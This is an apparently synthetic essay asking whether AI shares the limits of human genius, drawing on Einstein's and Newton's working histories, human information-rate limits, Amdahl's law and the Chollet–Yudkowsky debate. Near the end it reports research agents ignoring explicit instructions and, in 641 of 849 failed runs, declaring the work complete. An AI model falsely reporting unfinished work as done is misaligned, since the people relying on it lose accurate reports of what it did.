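# Whether AI shares the limits of human genius

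## What is being compared when an AI is set beside Newton or Einstein?

Isaac Newton (1642–1727) and Albert Einstein (1879–1955) are the usual standards for human intellect. Newton formulated the theory of universal gravity and invented a version of the calculus. Einstein replaced Newton's account of gravity with the general theory of relativity, in which matter curves space and time. People who discuss artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that requires intelligence when people do it, often refer to the two men when describing what a machine could do. Some argue that machines will have limits because even Newton and Einstein did. Others argue that a machine can't do what Einstein did unless it thinks as he did. Newton and Einstein also appear in forecasts of superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains.

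### Different steps, different limits, higher limits

Someone who says that an AI "thinks differently" from Einstein may mean that it works by different internal steps (a process difference, whether or not the results differ), that it has different limits, or that its limits are higher. A limit is something a mind cannot do, either at all or with a given amount of time, evidence or other resources. A pocket calculator and a chess engine are enough to show that these three claims, which people often conflate, are distinct.

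A calculator adds by switching circuits on and off, while a person adds column by column and carries. This process difference does not by itself show whether their limits differ. If one calculator works internally in binary and another in decimal digits, but both show eight digits and answer equally fast, a user could not find a sum that only one of them can do. A process difference also does not mean that the machine can do more. An eight-digit calculator is far quicker than any person at a long sum, but it cannot multiply two nine-digit numbers exactly, which a patient person can do with a pencil.

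A chess engine picks its moves by searching through the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions and works back to the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. On a computer ten times as fast, the same engine will search deeper and play better, so its limits are higher although it follows the same steps. If two copies run on equal computers, one with a table of solved endgames and the other with a book of openings, they follow the same procedure but make mistakes in different places, and neither may well be stronger overall. The best engines easily beat people at chess but cannot add up a shopping bill, so a claim that one system has higher limits than another has to specify the task.

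The argument that AI cannot find what Einstein found because it does not reason as he did has a gap. It needs the further premise that only steps like Einstein's lead to the result, and that premise is partly historical, since it depends on what steps he took. The argument from human limits has a different gap. Any mind very likely has some limits, but we can't infer from this where a machine's limits lie, or which human limits come from the brain and would not bind a machine.

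### Turing's reply

Worries about whether machines think the way people do are as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He raised what he considered a very strong objection to his own proposal, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and so fail the game unfairly. He answered that if a machine can nevertheless play the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

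Turing's reply covers only machines that succeed at the game. Success would make the inner difference harmless for his purpose, but failure would prove little, because a machine could think well and imitate people badly. Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would also do very poorly, because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. In one sample exchange, the witness is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing does not remark on the error, but it suits the game, because a machine does better by hiding abilities that exceed ours. The game therefore tests likeness to people and is a poor way to find out whether a machine could match Newton's results.

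Turing also argued that digital computers are universal, meaning that one with enough storage and the right program can reproduce the behaviour of any machine that moves through distinct states, "considerations of speed apart". Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design he never completed, would have worked with wheels and cards. Turing estimated that it would have been about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer of his own day, though both could have followed the same instructions. The steps a machine follows therefore don't depend on what it is made of, but speed alone can determine whether it finishes in time to be useful. Turing also allowed for machines whose builders used largely experimental methods and cannot satisfactorily describe how the machines operate, a description that fits today's best-known AI systems fairly well.

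### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A neural network does simple arithmetic in a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Large models have billions of weights or more, which start out random.

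In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave probability p to the token that really came next, its penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without bound as p approaches 0. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would reduce the penalty, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. This repeats with new stretches of text, through trillions of tokens. Nobody writes in a rule of grammar or a method for long division, so if the model ends up with one, it is because having it lowered the penalty.

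The training penalty depends only on the network's prediction, not on how the network reached it. To predict the last line of a worked proof, a network may need some process that serves the same purpose as following the proof, but it need not follow the proof as the mathematician did. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether its steps resemble a person's.

Developers usually go on to train the model on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. An action can be an entire written solution. The model produces many attempts at a problem, which may be scored by human raters or by an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The procedure then makes the tokens in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Text prediction alone trains a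 model to write what people would have written. Reinforcement learning weakens that tendency, because a solution no person would have written scores as well as a familiar one if it passes the check. But this method requires a way to score attempts, and a physicist looking for a new theory of gravity in 1907 had no ready-made one.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could surpass people, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence thinks as a very large coordinated group, and is best at work that its members can divide. A quality superintelligence thinks better, and can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that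 other animals cannot.

A speed superintelligence need not differ from a human mind in its process. It could be an exact copy of Einstein's mind running a thousand times faster. His eight years of work on gravity would then take about three days, assuming he spent them all thinking and never waited for colleagues or astronomers. A collective superintelligence could consist of ordinary minds. Some difference in the steps seems hard to avoid only in a quality superintelligence. Bostrom also held that each form could eventually produce the others, so they differ more in what they can do directly than in what they could bring about in the end.

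Some readers discussing the guide doubted that genius increases in proportion to the number of minds. One noted that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and had Newton, while today's far larger scientific workforce has not produced proportionally more Newtons. Others replied that the early scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. The evidence on both sides was weak, and a history of single discoveries cannot settle the dispute, though it can show more about what a genius did.

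### Einstein from 1907 to 1915

Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years, and much of his working record survives. In 1907 he was writing a review of his 1905 special theory of relativity, which deals with observers in steady, unaccelerated motion, and he could not fit gravity into it. According to Norton's reconstruction in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (2020), the simple relativistic theories of gravity that Einstein tried made a body's fall depend on its sideways speed, which contradicted the old finding that all bodies fall alike. To solve this problem, he assumed that physics in a uniformly accelerating laboratory is the same as physics in a laboratory at rest in a uniform gravitational field. He later named this assumption the principle of equivalence. It gave him one example of a gravitational field in which all bodies fall alike, which he could study and try to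 generalise. He inferred that gravity slows clocks and, in 1911, that the Sun should bend starlight by an observable amount.

By 1912 he had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time. In it the speed of light, c, varies from place to place and plays the part of Newton's gravitational potential. The field equation, which states how matter produces the field, was

Δc = kcσ

where σ is the density of matter, k is a constant and Δ adds up the second derivatives of c in the three directions of space. In a uniformly accelerating laboratory c rises in a straight line with height. Its second derivatives are therefore zero, which is what the equation demands of empty space, and principle and equation agreed. Then Einstein discovered that the equation violated the conservation of momentum. The repair was an extra term, (∇c)²/2c, which depends on the slope of c. A straight-line rise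 has a slope, so the repaired equation no longer accepted the very field from which he had started. He kept the equation and shrank the principle, allowing it only for infinitely small regions. For Norton this is the telling moment: when a celebrated principle met a workaday requirement, the workaday requirement won.

In the summer of 1912 Einstein moved to Zurich, where he began working with Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and old classmate. Einstein had come to see gravity as the curvature of spacetime. To describe it he needed the metric tensor, a table of ten independent quantities at each point that converts small differences in coordinates into intervals of space and time. Norton, who studied the notebook Einstein kept in these months, reads its first pages on gravity as the work of a beginner. Einstein checks whether an expression is invariant and finds that it is not. Some pages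 later he writes down the Riemann tensor, the standard measure of curvature, with Grossmann's name beside it.

Einstein built a candidate for the new field equations from the Riemann tensor. He showed that in suitable coordinates it reduced to Newton's law for weak gravity, and noted that the result was certain. Then he tested it on static fields, and it seemed to fail because he had wrongly assumed that only one of the metric's ten components varies from place to place in a weak static field. He dropped the candidate, wrote down another on the next page, and dropped that one too. Historians still disagree about why he rejected the second. Most contributors to the standard study of his notebook think he treated his choice of coordinates as a law of the theory, which ruined its generality. Norton thinks he knew the choice was free but misunderstood what coordinates represent. Either way, Janssen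 and Renn point out in *Untying the Knot* that Einstein had already looked at the right equations in 1912, some three years before they appeared in print.

In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. According to Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, it had all the ingredients of general relativity except the correct field equations. Einstein had wanted generally covariant equations, which keep their form in every coordinate system, but the *Entwurf* equations kept theirs only in some. Norton's calculation shows a worse defect. For fields of the 1912 kind in empty space, the equations allow only a constant c, which means no gravity. Einstein defended the theory for more than two years.

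Einstein's earlier theory of gravity collapsed in the autumn of 1915. According to *Arch and scaffold* (Janssen and Renn, 2015), his letters show that he discovered in September that its equations failed for a rotating frame of reference, and in October that his proof of their uniqueness was invalid. That summer he had lectured on the theory in Göttingen to David Hilbert, one of the great mathematicians of the time, who was now looking for field equations himself. Einstein sent the Prussian Academy a paper on each of four successive Thursdays.

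In the paper of 4 November he returned to the second candidate from the notebook. A week later he achieved general covariance at the price of a speculative assumption about the nature of matter. On 18 November he accounted for the 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory left unexplained. On 25 November he added one term, discarded the assumption and had the final equations, which physicists now write as

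Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

with the curvature of spacetime on the left and matter and energy on the right.

Hilbert had presented his own equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein, and so seemed to have found them first. But Janssen and Renn conclude from page proofs of his paper, found in the late 1990s, that his November version was not generally covariant and was in important ways closer to the *Entwurf* theory. Hilbert removed the restriction on covariance before the paper came out in March 1916.

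### What Einstein remembered

Late in life Einstein maintained that the equations of general relativity "could only be found by a purely formal principle", meaning general covariance. Janssen and Renn call such statements highly misleading as a description of what he did. They think he had a motive for making them, since he was by then looking for a unified field theory through mathematical elegance, and a precedent from 1915 helped justify that approach. In their reconstruction, he used his failed theory as scaffolding for the new one, keeping its framework and changing only the definition of the gravitational field. They concede that no document settles whether he made this change before or after returning to the Riemann tensor. Norton finds that Einstein also removed nearly all the false steps from the stories he built around thought experiments.

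Reports from closer to the event are better, though hardly neutral. In the first November paper, Einstein admitted a "fateful prejudice" about the gravitational field and presented the new equations as a triumph of mathematics. The notebook is the best evidence because he was not writing it for anyone else.

This matters for arguments that infer what an AI cannot do from how Einstein thought. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) grants that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions, but argues that it could not make the "jump" to those assumptions. Zahavy treats the jump as abduction (proposing a new hypothesis to explain a surprising fact) and argues that Einstein made it by simulating physical situations in his imagination, which a system trained on text cannot do.

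Zahavy takes the chronology from Norton, but the argument relies mostly on Einstein's insight of 1907, the part of the story Einstein most liked to tell. Norton's history only partly supports that emphasis. The equivalence principle gave Einstein a vital clue, that the spacetime of special relativity already contains gravity as a special case. But it also produced fields that contradicted his theories of 1912 and 1913, and he set it aside when momentum conservation required him to. Even a perfect account of how Einstein reached his theory would leave open whether there are other ways to reach it.

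By contrast, Yudkowsky (2008) argued in an older essay, *Einstein's Superpowers*, that people treat Einstein as a different kind of being, when many comparably brilliant people only lacked an important problem, a good approach to it, years of persistence or the luck of being first. One reader objected that Einstein's genius may have consisted precisely in choosing the problem and recovering from wrong turns. The Zurich notebook gives some support to both views, since it is full of mistakes that a competent colleague might have made, and Einstein kept going after every one.

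### Newton from 1665 to 1687

Newton helped start the legend that he discovered nearly everything at home in Lincolnshire while plague closed Cambridge. In a passage written much later in life, he dated the calculus, the theory of colours and the idea that gravity reaches the Moon to 1665 and 1666. He added that he had compared the force on the Moon with gravity on Earth and "found them answer pretty nearly".

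Westfall (2004), in *Newton, Sir Isaac*, checks these claims against the manuscripts, and those about mathematics hold up best. Newton taught himself from Descartes and John Wallis, and a tract of October 1666 contains general methods for finding tangents and areas. Westfall thinks the tract made him Europe's leading mathematician, though nobody else knew of it. An Oxford University Press post on Newton's papers adds that his notebooks from about this time include careful notes on the work of other leading mathematicians.

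Newton's work on optics was half finished. He had looked at a thread through a prism and seen its red and blue ends appear to separate. He then sent a narrow beam of sunlight through a prism onto a wall 22 feet away. It made a patch of colours five times as long as it was wide, where uniform light should have made a round one. He concluded that sunlight is a mixture of different kinds of light, but his theory reached its final form only around 1669.

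Gravity was the least developed of the three. The Moon is about sixty Earth radii away, so a force that falls off with the square of distance should be 60² = 3600 times weaker there than at the Earth's surface. Newton used a wrong figure for the size of the Earth and got more than 4000. He was also comparing gravity with the Moon's tendency to fly outwards, and his paper doesn't mention a universal attraction. Gorelik, in *Could Galileo discover the law of universal gravitation in 1611*, notes that prominent historians have disbelieved Newton's account of 1666 and the falling apple. Gorelik responds with a hypothetical route by which Galileo could have reached the law in 1611. If the route works, an early insight was possible, but that isn't evidence that Newton had one.

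Newton returned to the problem of orbits because other people asked him about it. In late 1679 Robert Hooke wrote to ask what path a body follows when it is attracted to a center by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*, he apparently found the answer and told nobody. In the summer of 1684 the astronomer Edmond Halley visited and asked the same question. Newton replied that the path was an ellipse but could not find his proof, and in November he sent nine folio pages with ten propositions. He worked on little else until early 1687, and the ten propositions grew into the 192 of the *Principia*, a book of about 500 pages.

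The best-known description of how Newton worked comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had collected many of Newton's private papers. In *Newton, the Man* (1946), Keynes attributed Newton's gift to his ability to concentrate on a single problem, for weeks if necessary, until he solved it. Keynes thought Newton made his discoveries by intuition and "dressed up" the proofs afterwards. The Victorian historian William Whewell provides independent support for the concentration, passing on a servant's report that Newton would often sit half-dressed on the side of his bed for much of the day while his meals waited on the table.

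The rest of Keynes's portrait is less reliable. He warned that the war had kept him from checking his impressions against his papers. In his version of the Halley story, Newton offers a proof within a few days, but Halley waited from summer until November. Keynes also suspected that Newton's experiments only verified what Newton already knew, which is hard to reconcile with the thread and prism experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that biographers of Newton often reveal almost as much about themselves as about him.

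Newton gave the same concentration to alchemy and biblical prophecy. Keynes thought the alchemical papers "wholly devoid of scientific value", while Westfall believes that alchemy helped change Newton's ideas about matter and so influenced his later natural philosophy. On either view, the way of thinking that produced the *Principia* produced nothing comparable in alchemy or prophecy, so even a faithful copy of Newton's process would not guarantee results like his.

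### Other minds, same results

The calculus did not depend on Newton's particular mind, since Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked out his own version in the autumn of 1675, most of a decade after Newton. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz's version was independent and ultimately more influential. Newton's supporters later accused Leibniz of plagiarism. Leibniz did see some of Newton's papers on a visit to London, but by Westfall's dating he had his system before he and Newton corresponded in 1676.

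Newton and Leibniz also thought about calculus differently. Newton pictured a curve as the path of a moving point and compared the point's velocities, partly to avoid infinitely small quantities, which he distrusted. Leibniz built his calculus on such quantities. They arrived at the same mathematics by different processes. Newton's work overlapped with that of others in smaller ways too. Christiaan Huygens had worked out the theory of uniform circular motion in 1659, before Newton did so independently, and Nicholas Mercator published work close to a special case of Newton's binomial series while Newton's own was still unpublished.

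Special relativity is a more mixed case. The formula that relates the times of two observers in relative motion,

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

was in circulation before Einstein's paper of 1905. Zahavy reports that predecessors such as the French mathematician Henri Poincaré referred to t′ as "fictitious time", where Einstein insisted that it was simply time. So the mathematics did not depend on Einstein. His reading of it may have, at least for a while.

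These overlaps are good evidence that the results did not depend on one man's habits of thought, but weaker evidence about minds unlike any human one, since everyone involved had a human brain and many had read the same books. For general relativity, even the evidence that another person would have found the theory is weak. Hilbert came close, but he had heard Einstein lecture and began from Einstein's problem. Einstein believed that without the principle of equivalence "no reasonable person" would have found the theory. Norton suggests that a well-known fact, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, might have given another physicist the same clue, but drops the suggestion because nobody, including Einstein, can know how that history would have gone.

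## Which limits of the human mind would an AI escape, and which would bind it too?

Einstein's work on gravity took eight years, partly because he had only one brain, working at human speed, and had to learn new mathematics with the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann. Astronomers then needed a total solar eclipse to test whether the Sun bends starlight as his theory predicted, and they got no usable measurement until 1919. A faster mind would have finished the theory sooner, and one that could copy Grossmann's knowledge could have skipped the lessons, but both would still have had to wait for an eclipse to test it.

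Some human limits come from biology, and a machine need not share them. Others come from mathematics, physics or the time events take, and these apply to any mind. Current AI systems also have limits that people mostly don't have.

### Ten bits per second

Speed is the most measured biological limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed most of a century of experiments and competitions and concluded that people act on about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which carry more information each.

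Slow fingers don't explain the figure. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it and then solve it without looking, so the studying can be timed separately. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 65/5.5, or 11.8 bits per second. Other activities give rates from about 5 to 50:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
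| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Expert Tetris | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Professional StarCraft (a fast strategy game) | 10 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The number is therefore an order of magnitude rather than a constant. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. So the rate measures how fast people make choices that affect the outcome, not how much work goes into each choice. Einstein could have written the fifteen or so symbols of his final field equation in seconds, but it took him eight years to work out which symbols to write.

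Slow neurons don't seem to explain why human behaviour is so slow. A neuron in the cortex typically fires only a few times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second. But Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron firing at its usual rate can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does through behaviour. The light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister regard this gap between the senses and behaviour, a factor of about 100 million, as unexplained.

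Part of the gap exists because people follow only one train of thought at a time. The retina processes every part of an image simultaneously, but even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought inherited this restriction from early animals, whose nervous systems had to steer one body towards one smell. They admit that this doesn't explain what in the brain causes it today. A shortage of neurons seems an unlikely cause, since a realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only 2000 of them, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. If their account is right, the restriction is an accident of how brains evolved, and a machine need not share it.

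A language model also produces its text one token at a time, but faster. Commercial models commonly write about 100 tokens a second. At about four characters per token and one bit per character, that is 400 bits per second, or forty times the typist's rate. An operator can also run thousands of copies at once. Zheng and Meister go further, saying that machines will clearly excel at any task people now perform because computing power doubles every two years. That does not follow from their measurements. Speed helps with tasks a machine can already do, but it does not correct bad reasoning.

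### Memory, copies and years of study

Working memory, the information a person can hold in mind and use at once, is also limited, often to about four items by psychologists' estimates. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations tend to stop at about three causal factors and six steps. Klein suspected that working memory sets this limit. Computer simulations can include tens of thousands of variables.

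A language model's closest equivalent to working memory is its context, the text it can take into account while writing the next token. Since 2024, developers have offered contexts of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. But comparing that with the four items a person can hold in working memory overstates the model's advantage. Sotala points out that human working memory is not like a computer's memory chips, and that people may differ in it mainly because some are better at separating relevant information from the rest. A larger store would not supply that skill. A model with several books in its context may still fail to connect a sentence in one with a sentence in another.

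People also run out of time. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, someone who took in 10 bits every second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is less than 4 gigabytes. Most of that dies with them. The AI researcher François Chollet has observed that as science grows, training takes longer and each researcher's field gets narrower. Yudkowsky, replying in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), put this down to the way people reproduce: "every time a new human is born you have to start over from scratch". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.)

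A trained model is a file of weights, so its owner pays for the training once and can then copy the result in minutes. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* adds that a team of AIs would never have to wait for its one expert, because someone could copy it. This is probably the clearest advantage machines have over people. Newton's successors had to learn what was in the *Principia* (1687) by studying it.

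However, the benefit of copies grows more slowly than their number. According to the same essay, a million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of speech between brains, which machines could avoid. So far, machines have not entirely avoided the problem. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), teams of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) did worse than their best member in one set of tests. The survey also describes tests in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. Those tests used models from 2024 and 2025, but copies of one model may well tend to have the same ideas.

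### Hard problems, energy and weather

Some problems are too big for any computer to solve by brute force. A delivery van can visit 81 addresses in about 6 × 10¹²⁰ orders. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. So nothing, however intelligent, could have found the shortest route by checking every order.

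Programs find the best routes for many such problems by ruling out huge numbers of orders without checking each one. A problem that is too hard for one method may therefore be solvable by a better one, which a better mind may find. For some problems, mathematicians have proved that every method must become impossibly slow as the problem grows. For many others, including the van's, they suspect this but have not proved it. These limits apply to both people and machines, but they give no reason to think that human methods are already close to the best possible.

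Computing also uses energy. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It applies to both brains and chips, but today's chips use far more energy per operation, so it doesn't yet limit them.

Chaos is a more practical obstacle. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the measured starting state grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose errors double every two days, and that better instruments and better analysis make the starting measurements 1000 times finer. The extra days of useful forecast, T, are the time the smaller error needs to grow back to the old size:

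2^(T/2) = 1000, so T = 2 × log₂ 1000 ≈ 20 days

Measurements a million times finer would extend a weather forecast by about 40 days. Each further 20 days would require measurements another 1000 times finer, for a superintelligence as much as for a weather service. A better mind could improve the theory behind the forecast and judge better which measurements to take. But once the theory is good enough, the error in the measured starting state limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

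### Waiting for experiments

Cells grow, planets move and metals corrode at their own speed. If a project consists partly of thinking and partly of waiting, faster thinking shortens only the first part. Computer engineers call the relevant formula Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

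If thinking takes 80% of a project's time and waiting takes the other 20%, making the thinking 100 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/100) = 1/0.208, or about 4.8. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 5 times faster, because the waiting would still take a fifth of the original time.

Yudkowsky accepts a loss of this kind but thinks it would be smaller. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. The formula gives 50 only if about 98% of the work is thinking. That seems high for AI research, where training a large model takes a lot of time and hardware. But the formula assumes that the researchers would keep dividing their work as before, and Yudkowsky expects them to adapt by choosing smaller experiments that finish sooner.

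For this reason, the quality of thought may eventually matter more than its speed. In the example above, a mind that was 100 times faster and also needed only half as many experiments would finish 1/(0.1 + 0.008), or about 9.3 times, faster. Halving the experiments nearly doubles the overall speedup, which no further increase in thinking speed could do. *Intermediate Superintelligence* leaves the size of this effect open. If AI research is mostly a series of small, laborious successes, superintelligent researchers might be about three times as productive as people, but if people routinely miss breakthroughs that their data would support, they might be a thousand times as productive.

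### What still holds back present AI

Today's systems also have weaknesses that mathematics and physics don't impose. One is that they need so much data to learn. Someone who listened to speech at 160 words a minute, 16 hours a day for 20 years, would hear about 1.1 billion words. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, at least several hundred times as much. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the person also sees, touches and moves, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits per second, although very little of that affects behaviour. Still, people learn to speak and reason from far fewer words than these models do, so not every mind needs trillions of them.

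Present models also learn little once training ends. In ordinary use a model's weights stay fixed, so anything it works out in one session survives only as text, either in its context or in notes it can read later. A physicist who spends a month on a failed theory comes away with notes and also with better judgement, which is hard for present models to accumulate.

People are again well ahead in energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A single chip in an AI data centre draws hundreds of watts or more, and a large model needs many chips. Those chips may serve many users at once, so the energy used per answer can still be small. But the brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible with far less power.

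AI's reliance on tasks with checkable answers is the limitation that matters most for comparisons with Einstein. Reinforcement learning favours such tasks, and most tests of AI research involve improving some fixed measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a more open-ended test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

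The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The failures were mostly due to poor judgement. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed direction. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents also lost track of explicit instructions about paper length and time use, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same failures.

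This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Developers have also released stronger models since. But the failures fit other evidence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts at AI research tasks under short time limits but lost to them under long ones. In tests of ten models with one popular tool for running agents, 641 of 849 failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. Einstein, by contrast, kept finding faults in theories he had already written down, though he took more than two years to give up the *Entwurf*.

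Present methods may still overcome these weaknesses. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was among the newest models, said that computers could not compare with a competent person at software engineering. By the summer of 2026, agents were doing the engineering for a research paper without help. Judging research is harder to score than writing code, so it may improve more slowly, but the outdated claim about software is a reason to be cautious about assuming that AI will stay weak at it.

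### How much room is there above us?

Even if machines escape the biological limits, they may gain little, because the world may be too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. In an early preprint of the same paper, Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued that errors accumulate in any forecast until the future becomes "too misty to compute". More computing power doesn't help beyond that point, and because decisions depend on predictions, this limits how intelligent any decision can be.

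Sotala accepts the limit but denies that it has to be close to human intelligence. The human brain has had to fit inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal, run on the energy a body can spare, and work with slow signals and unreliable ion channels. These constraints have nothing to do with how predictable the world is, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at exactly the level that human bodies allow.

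Some of Sotala's evidence comes from forecasting tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events. The best of them, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 in the first year on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, while other participants scored 0.37. Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. They had ordinary brains and probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. So modestly better thinking can let people predict much further ahead, at least over a year or so.

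The evidence is less encouraging over longer periods. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-range political forecasting is impossible, citing a study by Philip Tetlock in which experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Sotala replies that what counts as unpredictable depends on who is predicting, since weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere. That point is fair, but no comparable theory of history is in sight, and even meteorologists still face the doubling of errors.

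Sotala also cites a long-running American study of exceptionally talented young people. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 3% of the top quarter later got tenure at a leading university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter. This suggests that extra ability keeps helping within the human range, although ambition and opportunity may explain some of the difference. The study can't show what happens beyond that range, and Sotala concedes that intelligence may have had diminishing returns all along. *Intermediate Superintelligence* takes that possibility seriously, because computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplication but by much less at chess, and the advantage may shrink further as problems become more open-ended.

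Sotala's argument seems right. It removes a reason for thinking that human ability is near the maximum, but does not show how far above us the maximum is. Sotala adds that an AI could not make a single plan that covers every possibility, but might still react to events faster and better than people, as a strong chess player can win without working out the whole game in advance.

### Chollet's octopus

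In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet made another argument against the idea of a machine that far exceeds us. He disputed the forecast that an AI slightly more capable than people would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and so on. He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He wrote that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language or other human abilities.

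He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of solving them beats chance. From this he inferred that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that we don't live in a world where all possible problems are equally common, and he used coin flips to explain the point. A rule that Laplace made famous sets the probability that the next flip will be heads, after M heads and N tails, at

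(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads from past flips, giving about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A real coin that has come up heads a thousand times will probably do so again, and the rule works well for real coins with any bias. It would be useless if every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, because past flips would then give no information about the next one. A person is more general than the rule, because someone who sees heads and tails alternate will expect the alternation to continue, while the rule goes on predicting about one half. Some minds can therefore be more general than others in the actual world, so the forecast's only requirement is met.

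Chollet's third argument was that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances and would solve the major outstanding problems, "which they don't in practice". From this he inferred that an AI with a superhuman brain would do no better than a smart person. Yudkowsky's answer is convincing. Human beings are nearly identical in design, and Einstein didn't have a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so we can't learn from his career what such a brain would do. Chollet's reasoning would also imply that no human could reach the Moon, because even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket.

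Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to the general rule that human performance limits machine performance was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human players after three days. No human could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters. The example does refute the rule, but Go is a special case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Sotala notes that in social life, by contrast, a system needs outside data to find out whether its predictions were right.

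Chollet's argument about culture holds up best. Einstein depended on the physics he inherited and on Grossmann, and Chollet expected future AIs to depend on civilisation, and contribute to it, much as people do. But that dependence doesn't limit a machine to the human level. A language model learns from an enormous share of what people have written, which exposes it to a wider range of human culture than any person encounters, though only at second hand. It still lacks much that people never write down, and it can't run an experiment without access to a laboratory.

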